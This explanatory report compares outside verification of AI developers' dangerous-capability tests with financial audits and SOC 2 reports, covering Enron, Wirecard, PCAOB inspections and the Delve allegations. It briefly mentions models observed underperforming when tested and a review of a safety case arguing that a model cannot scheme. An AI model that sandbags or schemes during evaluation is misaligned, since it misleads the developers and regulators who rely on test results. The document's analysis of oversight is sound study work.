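# Developer-run AI testing with outside verification

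## What it means to verify a developer's own tests

In outside verification, the company that built an AI model tests it for dangerous abilities, and someone outside the company checks whether the reported results are accurate and well supported. This verifier examines the methods, may repeat some of the tests, and publishes a conclusion, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts. Finance, carbon markets and US defense contracting have similar arrangements, and since 2025 a few AI developers have let outsiders check parts of their safety work. Verification is one way to address the conflict of interest that arises because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money from releasing it.

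### Dangerous-capability tests and who runs them

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Testers give the model suitable tools and score its attempts at tasks that stand in for the harmful activity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a typical set of hacking tests for one company's model. The model attempted "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. These ranged from undergraduate to professional difficulty. Eight further challenges tested reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security. The developer concluded that the model had reached neither of the two danger levels, though it had crossed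 an early-warning line for one of them.

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, says its members themselves set the level of hacking ability that calls for more safeguards, judge whether a model has reached it, and determine which safeguards suffice. Developers base release decisions partly on the results of these assessments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

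Developers run most of these tests because they have the model first, along with the computing power and the staff who know how it works. They also decide who else gets access to the model and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" in their published policies, and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Most outside evaluators so far have worked through an external interface, sending prompts to a saved version of the model and reading its responses.

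Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for rigorous outside checks on AI companies, describes a structural conflict of interest in which the same firm pursues capability, speed and market position and also judges when its own system is too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. The firm loses market share if extra testing lets a less cautious competitor release first, whereas much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

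*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes the argument furthest, calling self-evaluation structurally unable to ensure safety because developers scope their tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch. It adds that even honest teams miss failures because their internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for the failures that people like them can imagine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a slower process in which each model released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next.

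Incentives explain why a developer might shade a result, but they don't show how often any developer has. Some developers have published results that didn't help them commercially. In 2025 several announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards. OpenAI later published a notice about critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. But an outside reader can't tell an honest low score from one shaded to suit the developer.

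### Three ways to arrive at a safety claim

Suppose a developer assembles 100 hazardous tasks and decides in advance that any model solving 20 or more will need stronger safeguards before release. It then reports that its new model solved 12.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the tests and reports the results alone. Readers get the number and some description of the method, and have to trust the company that both are accurate. Such claims are common. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* places its models below the company's highest danger level for hacking, citing the company's own cybersecurity tests, in which the models could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

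Under outside verification, the 12 is still the developer's number, and the verifier tries to find out whether it is credible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes several ways to do this. A re-run repeats a test that the developer has already reported. A methodology review judges whether the test's design supports the conclusion, without repeating the test. A broader review examines the whole argument, from the results to the decision to release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a broader review, in which outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's written argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found that the argument had important gaps relative to the rigour a deployment decision demands, and they attributed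 these gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind in particular.

In independent testing, the outsider designs and runs its own test instead of using the developer's 100 tasks. Its result might be 9 of 40 on quite different tasks, which can't be compared directly with 12 of 100. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, works this way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems, covering subjects that include hacking, chemistry and biology. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the models, computing power and funding it needs, so an outsider that designs its own test may still depend on others to run it.

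### The vocabulary of assurance

Accountants have precise terms for this kind of work, and AI researchers have started to borrow from accounting. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) draws on business accounting for its prototype's report template. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces an international standard for checking claims other than historical financial information. In what the standard calls an attestation engagement, someone else does the measuring and the verifier judges whether the result is free of important misstatement. In a direct engagement, the verifier does the measuring. This distinction is close to the one between verifying a developer's test and testing from scratch.

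Every verification starts with an assertion, the specific claim being examined, such as "this model solved 12 of these 100 tasks, below the threshold of 20." An attestation is a signed statement that the assertion is true, made by the company or by a verifier who has examined it. The criteria are the standard for judging the claim, which here are the task set, the rule for counting a task as solved, and the threshold. The evidence is mainly the run log, which records the model version, settings, prompts, outputs, scores and failures. The verifier judges the evidence against the criteria so that a reader, perhaps a regulator or a customer, can decide how far to rely on the claim.

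A verifier can do all this carefully and still mislead the reader if the criteria are poor. The standard requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it counts in an engagement's favour if the intended readers helped to choose them. In AI testing, the developer usually chooses the criteria. Even "solved" can be defined in different ways. If a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten, a lenient rule counts the task as solved and a strict rule doesn't, so the same run log might yield 12 solved tasks or 25.

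Verifiers can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the verifier gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion that the developer's figure is right in all important respects. For limited assurance, the verifier does less work and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggested the figure was wrong. A limited conclusion could rest on some interviews and a look at ten of the 100 transcripts, though a hurried reader may mistake it for reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance is not proof either, because the evidence will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive", in the standard's words. A verifier that cannot get the evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason alone.

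Materiality is the size at which an error could change a reader's decision. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 tasks, and the reader's decision depends on whether it solved at least 20. A recount of 14 would not affect the decision, but a recount of 21 could. Small errors can also add up. Four scoring mistakes that each hide two solved tasks would together bring the count to 20, though none would matter alone. If the developer had reported 19, a single solved task wrongly scored as a failure would be material. Materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what the reader needs to know, not on how thoroughly the verifier checked.

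A verifier checks only what it agreed to examine, known as the scope. One engaged to check the hacking tasks may correctly confirm the 12 while worse results on biology tasks go unexamined. The text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants suggests that a verifier hired to examine one part of a larger subject consider whether the company has more significant programs, with less favourable outcomes, that it is not reporting.

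### How "12 of 100" could mislead

The reported result could go wrong in at least six ways. One is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance.

| What is wrong | Developer alone | Outside verification | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: the scoring script missed nine solved tasks | Only if staff recheck | Yes, from the run log or a re-run | A conflicting score may hint at it |
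| Wrong version: the developer tested an earlier model than the one it released | Only if staff recheck | Yes, if the verifier can match the log to the released model | Only if the outsider has the released model |
| Weak elicitation: better tools would have raised the score | Only with more effort | A methodology review may; an exact re-run will not | Yes, if the outsider is more skilled |
| Unreported runs: other runs scored 20 or more | Staff may know; readers will not | Only with a complete record of runs | No, though a high score may raise suspicion |
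| Wrong tasks: the puzzles do not resemble real attacks | Only if staff question their own design | A methodology review may; a re-run will not | Yes, if the outsider chooses better tasks |
| A hazard nobody tested | No | Only if the scope includes the choice of hazards | Only if the outsider thinks of it |

Re-running a test is a good way to find mistakes in how it was carried out. The Frontier Model Forum lists implementation errors, biased scoring and surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt among the problems that re-runs reveal. A re-run seldom produces exactly the same score, because models answer differently from one run to the next. If a model has a 12% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, it will usually pass between about 6 and 18 of them, so a re-run that yields 16 does not show that the developer did anything wrong.

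An exact re-run also reproduces every flaw in the test's design. If the original test didn't draw out the model's full ability, the re-run won't either, and a model that underperforms when tested, as researchers have observed in experiments, may do so again. To find these flaws, a verifier has to judge the design, for instance whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. But reviewers who work from documents alone miss faults that appear only when the test runs, so a thorough verifier needs to do some re-running and some review of the design.

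Unreported runs are harder to detect. A model with a one-in-five chance of passing each task has an expected score exactly at the threshold, but it scores 12 or lower on about 2.5% of runs. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one score that low is about 23%, and a developer that publishes only that run has reported a true number. Accountants count omissions as misstatements, so selective reporting falls within a verifier's job in principle. Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit lasting months and sampling the testing logs could catch cherry-picked results, but they warn that it would miss problems in whatever it did not sample.

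No arrangement deals well with hazards that nobody tested for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, and a clean result may mean only that the tests missed the failures. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

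### Should the testing stay with the developer?

The case for verification is largely practical. Designing a good test from scratch takes time, computing power and people who combine skill at elicitation with knowledge of the hazard, and the Frontier Model Forum describes such people as scarce. A verifier can instead concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. The developer's staff can test internal versions that outsiders may never see, and fewer copies of hazardous tasks and lightly guarded models need to leave the developer's premises. Security is a constraint on outside scrutiny, though perhaps a shrinking one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that secure facilities can support deeper outside scrutiny, but that practice lags behind what is possible. Two questions remain open: whether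 a verifier with a few weeks and a sample of the evidence can reach a conclusion worth relying on, and how much a developer can hold back before that becomes impossible.

However, a verifier works within choices the developer has already made. If the tasks are too easy to fail or the threshold is too high to reach, accurately confirming the 12 lends outside credibility to a test that was unlikely to produce an unwelcome result. The verifier may also depend on the developer for access and sometimes for pay. Similar dependence served investors poorly when auditors passed the accounts of Enron and Wirecard. Independent testing does more to reduce the developer's control over the test than the evaluator's dependence on the developer. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who had authority over the design but not over the infrastructure never gained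 more than partial independence. The value of verification therefore depends heavily on the terms of the engagement, including who chooses the verifier and sets the scope, whether the public learns when a developer refuses to hand over a record, and whether the verifier could discover a run that the developer did not mention.

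## How the financial audit works and how it fails

The financial audit is the most familiar example of an outsider checking a company's measurements of itself. Each year a public company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm examines them and publishes an opinion. In the United States, the rules for these audits come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Auditors look for evidence that the company did not produce wherever they can.

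### From the accounts to the opinion

When managers present accounts as fair, they make a series of assertions, some only implied. One category in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15* is existence or occurrence, meaning that the listed assets exist and the recorded transactions took place. Another is completeness, meaning that the accounts leave nothing out. Auditors test these two in opposite directions. To check that recorded sales happened, they start from the ledger and look for the shipping documents behind each entry. To check that no debts are missing, they have to start from other records, such as payments made after the end of the year, and look for bills that never reached the ledger.

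Before testing anything, auditors work out where error or fraud is most likely. In the US, they must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue. Auditors also test internal controls, the routines that prevent mistakes and theft, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also send it. If the controls work, auditors can examine fewer transactions. A large company records millions of them, so auditors typically check the biggest and a sample of the rest against invoices, contracts and bank statements.

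Some of the best evidence comes from banks and customers, who keep their own records of their dealings with the company. In a confirmation, the auditor asks them directly what balance their records show. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) requires the auditor to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies, so that the company cannot alter them. A blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance, may give more reliable evidence than one that gives the company's figure for the bank to confirm, though fewer recipients may reply. Auditors must also watch for signs of tampering, such as a reply from an unexpected address, and must not use an intermediary whose safeguards the company can override.

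The auditor also has to set a figure for materiality. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) requires a specific amount for the financial statements as a whole and a lower limit, called tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts. Suppose a company reports a pre-tax profit of $20 million. Its auditor sets materiality at 5% of profit, or $1 million, and tolerable misstatement at $600,000. The auditor checks $3 million of the $30 million in invoices that customers owe and finds an overstatement of $50,000. If the other invoices are wrong at the same rate, the total overstatement is about $500,000, which is within the limit for a single account. The auditor then finds that the company has overstated its inventory by $550,000, also within the limit. Together the errors come to $1.05 million, more than the $1 million allowed for the statements as a whole, so the auditor will ask for a correction.

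The 5% figure is only a rule of thumb. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned that a smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast or raises managers' pay. Suppose the company's bank can recall a loan if profit falls below $19.8 million. An overstatement of $300,000, or 1.5%, would then conceal a breach of the loan's terms. By contrast, *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, a study by Acito, Burks and Johnson of companies' correspondence with the SEC, found that in most of the cases reviewed, managers had called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings.

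An audit ends in one of four opinions. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor can give an unqualified or "clean" opinion if it concludes that the accounts are fair in all material respects. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the other three. A qualified opinion is clean except for a stated problem, such as the $1.05 million if the company refused to correct it. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, usually because there was too little evidence to form one. The SEC generally does not accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so public companies nearly always make the corrections their auditors insist on. Investors therefore rarely see anything except a clean opinion, and rarely learn how much the company had to correct to get it.

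### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave Enron clean opinions on its accounts through 2000. Enron had shifted debts and failing investments into partnerships run by its finance chief and other employees, and left these partnerships out of its accounts. Accounting rules allowed this only if outside investors had put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital and stood to lose it. In a partnership called Chewco, a side agreement protected part of the outsiders' stake with cash collateral, so too little of it was at risk. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had not shown the auditors this agreement. By then, Enron had cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million and filed for bankruptcy.

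Andersen had also knowingly let some errors pass. For 1997, its staff proposed corrections of $51 million, almost half of Enron's reported profit of $105 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen accepted this on the grounds that the sum was small compared with Enron's profits in more normal years. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

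After the SEC began asking questions, Andersen employees shredded documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but this came too late to save the firm.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts personally, and managers to report on internal controls. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The act moved the power to hire and pay the auditor from management to a committee of independent board members. The profession had regulated its own audits of public companies, relying on accounting firms to review one another. The act ended this and gave the Public Company Accounting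 Oversight Board (PCAOB) power to inspect and discipline the firms.

### What the inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. They re-examine parts of selected audits. The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. In 2025 the inspectors looked at 780 audits and 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The Big Four in the table are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80% of the market value of US-listed companies.

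| Audit firms | Deficiency rate, 2024 | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms (Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

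These rates do not describe audits in general, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk and only some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, reports only one restatement among 312 audits reviewed in 2025, apparently audits by the six largest firms (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but a company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find one.

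The steep fall in 2025 is in dispute. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, George Kramer (2026) calculates that earlier trends pointed to a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%. The actual rate was 8%, and he puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that its board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but he admits that this is speculation about a process that the law keeps confidential.

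The suspicion that inspectors went easy on the firms comes amid changes at the PCAOB. Since 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of its board members, and Canadian Accountant reports a 9% budget cut and the loss of about 5% of its staff. Disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). None of this proves that inspections became softer. However, Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports that the Big Four's deficiency rate had earlier risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, and changes in how strict inspections were could explain part of both that rise and the later fall. Outside the United States, the deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections rose slightly for firms in global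 networks and fell for other firms. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a worldwide survey of audit regulators, which found that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly again in 2025.

### Wirecard and the missing confirmation

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had given it clean audit opinions for about a decade. Sarbanes-Oxley did not govern Wirecard's audit, but the European Union had tightened its own audit rules in 2014, and confirming bank balances was already a standard audit procedure.

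Wirecard said that trustees in Asia held the money on its behalf. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about accounts said to hold up to €1 billion, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. By 2020 the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY asked them to confirm this, both said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on listed companies and other businesses of public interest as new clients.

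The failure was in how EY applied the method, since asking the bank directly would have exposed the fraud earlier. US regulators had seen similar lapses. In its notice on the new confirmation standard, the SEC cites repeated inspection findings and enforcement cases, including some against auditors who had lost control of the confirmation process. The standard, which the PCAOB adopted in 2023, requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or to see the outside record directly. Most auditors already did so, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation* (2023).

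### When the audited company pays

Enron and Wirecard each paid the firm that audited its accounts. Investors and lenders rely on an audit, but the company being audited is the customer and can switch auditors. A strict auditor risks losing years of fees, while the harm from a lenient opinion falls mostly on other people and may never come to light. This can matter even when the auditor isn't corrupt, because many accounting questions have a range of defensible answers, and an auditor who wants to keep a client can consistently choose answers near the end the client prefers.

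An audit firm's reputation is worth more to it than any one client, but that may not keep the people who handle a large client strict. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm as a whole had good reason to be strict. The partner in charge and the Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Experimental evidence also points to a conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Pollution auditors in India reported more truthfully under a package of reforms that stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

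Regulators have kept the company-pays model but added safeguards. Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, which removes much of the extra income they could lose by displeasing a client but leaves the audit fee. It also requires the lead partner on each audit to step down after five years. The firm can stay for decades, so a new partner inherits both the client and colleagues' past judgments. European law requires large public companies to change audit firms, generally after ten years, though countries can allow longer. The PCAOB considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2014, after companies and auditors objected to the cost and the loss of knowledge about each client.

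Investors can also sue an auditor that misses a fraud, which gives firms a reason to be careful. But Andersen's collapse left only four very large firms, and losing another would leave many multinationals with little choice of auditor. In 2005 prosecutors agreed to defer, and later dropped, a criminal case against KPMG over tax shelters, and the firm survived. Inspection can also fail if auditors learn in advance which audits will be examined. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in a case that partly concerned its use of leaked PCAOB inspection plans. Some of its staff had used the leak to improve their paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

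Critics of plans for AI developers to hire their own auditors point to the same conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw a verifier's accreditation, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay verifiers. The PCAOB's recent history suggests such a body would need protection from political pressure as well as from the firms it inspects.

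### How far the comparison with AI tests holds

Company accounts use double entry, which records every transaction in at least two places. A $10,000 sale on credit adds $10,000 to revenue and $10,000 to what customers owe. Anyone who invents a sale must therefore also invent a debt or some cash. Wirecard had to record its invented profits as assets, and much of that was a bank balance that the bank could deny holding. AI tests lack this structure. If a developer runs a hacking test ten times and keeps only the lowest score, the remaining records still look consistent. The other nine runs might appear in records of computing use, but no bookkeeping rule requires those records to match the test results.

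There are also few outsiders with records that could be checked against the developer's. The developer usually controls the systems that hold the model, the prompts and the outputs. A cloud provider may know how much computing power the developer used, but not what it was for. An outside evaluator that ran some of the tests has its own copy of those results. This is the nearest equivalent to a bank's reply to an auditor, but the evaluator can confirm only the tests it took part in.

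Accounting standards are far more settled than standards for AI tests, although they still leave room for judgment. Enron, for example, booked years of expected profit on long contracts at once, using its own estimates and a method the SEC had allowed. AI developers have even more freedom because no accepted rules define a fair test of hacking ability or how hard testers must try to bring that ability out. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for developers' work with outside assessors as nascent, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. AI tests also lack a common unit. Auditors can add an inventory error to an error in customers' debts because both are measured in dollars, but there is no sensible way to add wrongly scored hacking tasks to wrongly scored biology tasks.

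Developers have internal controls that a verifier could test much as a financial auditor would. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary skills in auditing computer systems transfer well to controls such as logging and access restrictions. They found little evidence that outside checks yet covered company-wide controls of this kind. Unlike a financial auditor, who cannot make last year's sales happen again, a verifier can also rerun an AI test if the developer has kept the same version of the model.

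But AI test results go out of date much faster than audited accounts. Accounts describe a year that is over, whereas a danger test is meant to indicate how a model will behave in use. Gomez and colleagues rate assurance about models as the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways to prompt a model or get around its safeguards. They also cite a 2024 estimate that a major model came out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would often reach a model after its successor was already in use.

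## SOC 2 and ISAE 3000 reports on technology companies' controls

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report evaluates a company's controls for their own sake, whereas financial auditors test controls partly to decide how many transactions to examine. A company that stores or processes other firms' data hires an accounting firm to examine how it protects that data, then shows the report to customers who would otherwise have to inspect the company themselves. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2. ISAE 3000 is a broader international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold SOC 2 reports, but these cover the security of their products, not the tests of whether a model is dangerous.

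### What ISAE 3000 requires

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued the current version of ISAE 3000 in 2013. It sets out how a verifier should accept an engagement, gather evidence and word a conclusion, but it leaves the criteria to people who know the subject. It can therefore govern reports on both data security and factory emissions.

The verifier doesn't have to be an accountant. According to the text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, other competent practitioners may use the standard if they follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as the accountants' own. An AI evaluation group could qualify in principle, but it would first need such rules. An accounting firm would already have them, but few accountants can judge a hacking test. The firm could bring in an outside expert, but it would have to assess the expert's competence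 and objectivity. IAASB (2026) amendments on using outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

Agreed-upon-procedures engagements look like assurance but fall outside ISAE 3000. In these engagements, an accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without drawing an overall conclusion. A verifier that repeated ten of a developer's tests and published only the scores would be doing something similar. Under ISAE 3000, the verifier must reach a conclusion unless it can't get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for readers. In that case, it must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

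American accountants carry out SOC 2 work under the AICPA's attestation standards, but one examination can satisfy both those standards and ISAE 3000. The accounting firm Schellman followed both when it examined Civilized Discourse Construction Kit, a company that hosts online discussion forums, for the *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026).

### What the company decides

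The company makes several choices before the accountant tests anything, including which services to examine, the type of report, the period it will cover and which "trust services categories" to include (KPMG, 2025). Of the five categories, only security is compulsory. It concerns protection against unauthorized access and damage. Availability means that the system works when customers need it. Processing integrity means that processing is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized", in Baker Tilly's summary of the AICPA definitions. Confidentiality covers secrets such as business plans, and privacy covers personal information.

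The company describes its system, lists its controls and signs an assertion that the controls meet the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year, and lists each test and its result. Failures are called exceptions.

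The company also decides what counts as part of the system. Many software companies rent servers from Amazon or Microsoft, and their reports usually leave out the cloud provider's controls. The accountant gives an opinion on the remaining controls and assumes that the provider's controls work. A customer who wants to know about physical security at the data center has to read the provider's own report.

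### One control from rule to exception

QuesTek is an Illinois company that sells software for designing metals and other materials. Its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026) covers March 2025 through February 2026. One of the AICPA's security criteria requires a company to remove users' credentials once they are no longer authorized, but it sets no deadline. Under QuesTek's own rule, departing employees lose access to its infrastructure and code-review tools within one business day.

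To test the rule, the auditor, Insight Assurance, sampled four former employees and inspected the tickets that recorded their departures. QuesTek had removed access late for two of them, and the auditor reported an exception of "two of four (50%)".

Such a small sample provides little information about how often the control failed, since two failures out of four are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. A clean result would not have been very reassuring either. If a company is late with one departure in five, a random sample of four will contain no late ones about 41% of the time. The sample also has to come from a complete list. If a manager never reported an employee's departure, that employee might be missing from the IT department's tickets but would still show up in payroll records.

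QuesTek's managers replied that the delays occurred after one IT employee left and before a replacement started. They said the human resources department would contact the outside IT contractor directly if this happened again. KPMG (2024) advises companies in this position to look for late removals among all departing staff, see whether other controls made up for the failure, and find out whether anyone used the open accounts. QuesTek's published reply mentions none of these checks. The auditor did not examine the reply and gave no opinion on it.

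In a larger failure described in the report, QuesTek missed its own deadline for fixing security flaws in 917 of 932 high-severity cases and 45 of 46 critical ones. Its managers blamed a contractor that had failed to send monthly reports and later went out of business. The auditor nevertheless gave a clean opinion, concluding that the controls had operated effectively "in all material respects". Exceptions don't automatically lead to a qualified opinion, because the auditor has to judge whether the company met the criteria despite them. QuesTek may have had other controls that limited the danger, but the opinion does not explain why missing the deadline 98% of the time was immaterial.

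Like QuesTek, Civilized Discourse Construction Kit got a clean opinion despite conspicuous exceptions. It skipped its quarterly review of user accounts in two of the four quarters that the auditor checked. Companies commonly use such reviews to catch accounts that should already have been closed.

Companies can also reduce their exceptions by writing easier rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, allows itself three days to remove a departing employee's access, according to its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025). Under a three-day rule, one or both of QuesTek's exceptions might have disappeared, even though the accounts would have stayed open just as long. A stricter company can therefore end up with a worse-looking report, although the accountant's opinion on design limits this somewhat, since a rule allowing 90 days would probably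 not count as suitable.

### The public version

SOC 2 reports are for people who know enough about the system to interpret them, such as customers, prospective customers and regulators. A company can ask for a SOC 3 report to share with the general public. It covers the same kind of examination but, as GBQ's *What is the SOC 3 Report?* explains, leaves out the individual controls, the tests and their results. It contains the auditor's opinion, the company's assertion and a short description of the system. IBM's *SOC 3 Report Relevant to Security and Availability*, for example, covers its public cloud platform from May through October 2025.

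A SOC 3 report on QuesTek would have shown the public the clean opinion but left out the late removals and the 917 overdue fixes. A short public statement can keep back details that would help an attacker, but it also hides how close the verifier came to a different conclusion.

### Fast reports and the Delve allegations

A company often buys a SOC 2 report because a customer has asked for one before signing a contract. The company then has more reason to want the report quickly and cheaply than to pay for a thorough examination. Software now does much of the preparation by automatically collecting evidence from a company's systems. QuesTek uses Drata, and METR uses a competing product, Vanta. Vanta's annual subscription revenue was about $220 million at the time of a 2025 funding round, according to *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

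KPMG credits these tools with making SOC 2 faster and more affordable, especially for small businesses, but points to a gap in what they can verify. A tool can confirm that encryption is on for every database it monitors, but someone still has to check whether it monitors every database that matters.

The reports also share a lot of text. Insight Assurance examined both QuesTek and METR, and both descriptions mention an inventory that records "device name, device type, vendor function, OS, location, and notes". A materials software company and an AI testing nonprofit are unlikely to have written those words independently. The auditor could still have tested the controls, and QuesTek's report contains exceptions that wouldn't come from a template.

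That distinction matters in the case of Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million. In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of fabricating evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved reports without properly checking them. The writer also alleged that auditors presented as American were Indian firms operating through US shell companies. According to Sacra, the allegations involve 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports. Inc. reported that Delve disputed the accusations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to other providers.

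Delve's explanation could account for similar descriptions and lists of controls, but not for the more serious accusations, that evidence was fabricated and that the auditor didn't write the conclusions. If the firm that assembles a company's evidence also writes the auditor's findings, no independent party has checked the evidence. The allegations remain unproven. The accounting commentator Blake Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, finds them specific enough to take seriously but has not verified them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal consequences.

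In a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA promises to look into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. The AICPA can discipline its members and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. It also requires firms to take part in peer review. Congress replaced peer review with PCAOB inspections for audits of public companies, but the PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 reports.

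### What AI developers' reports cover

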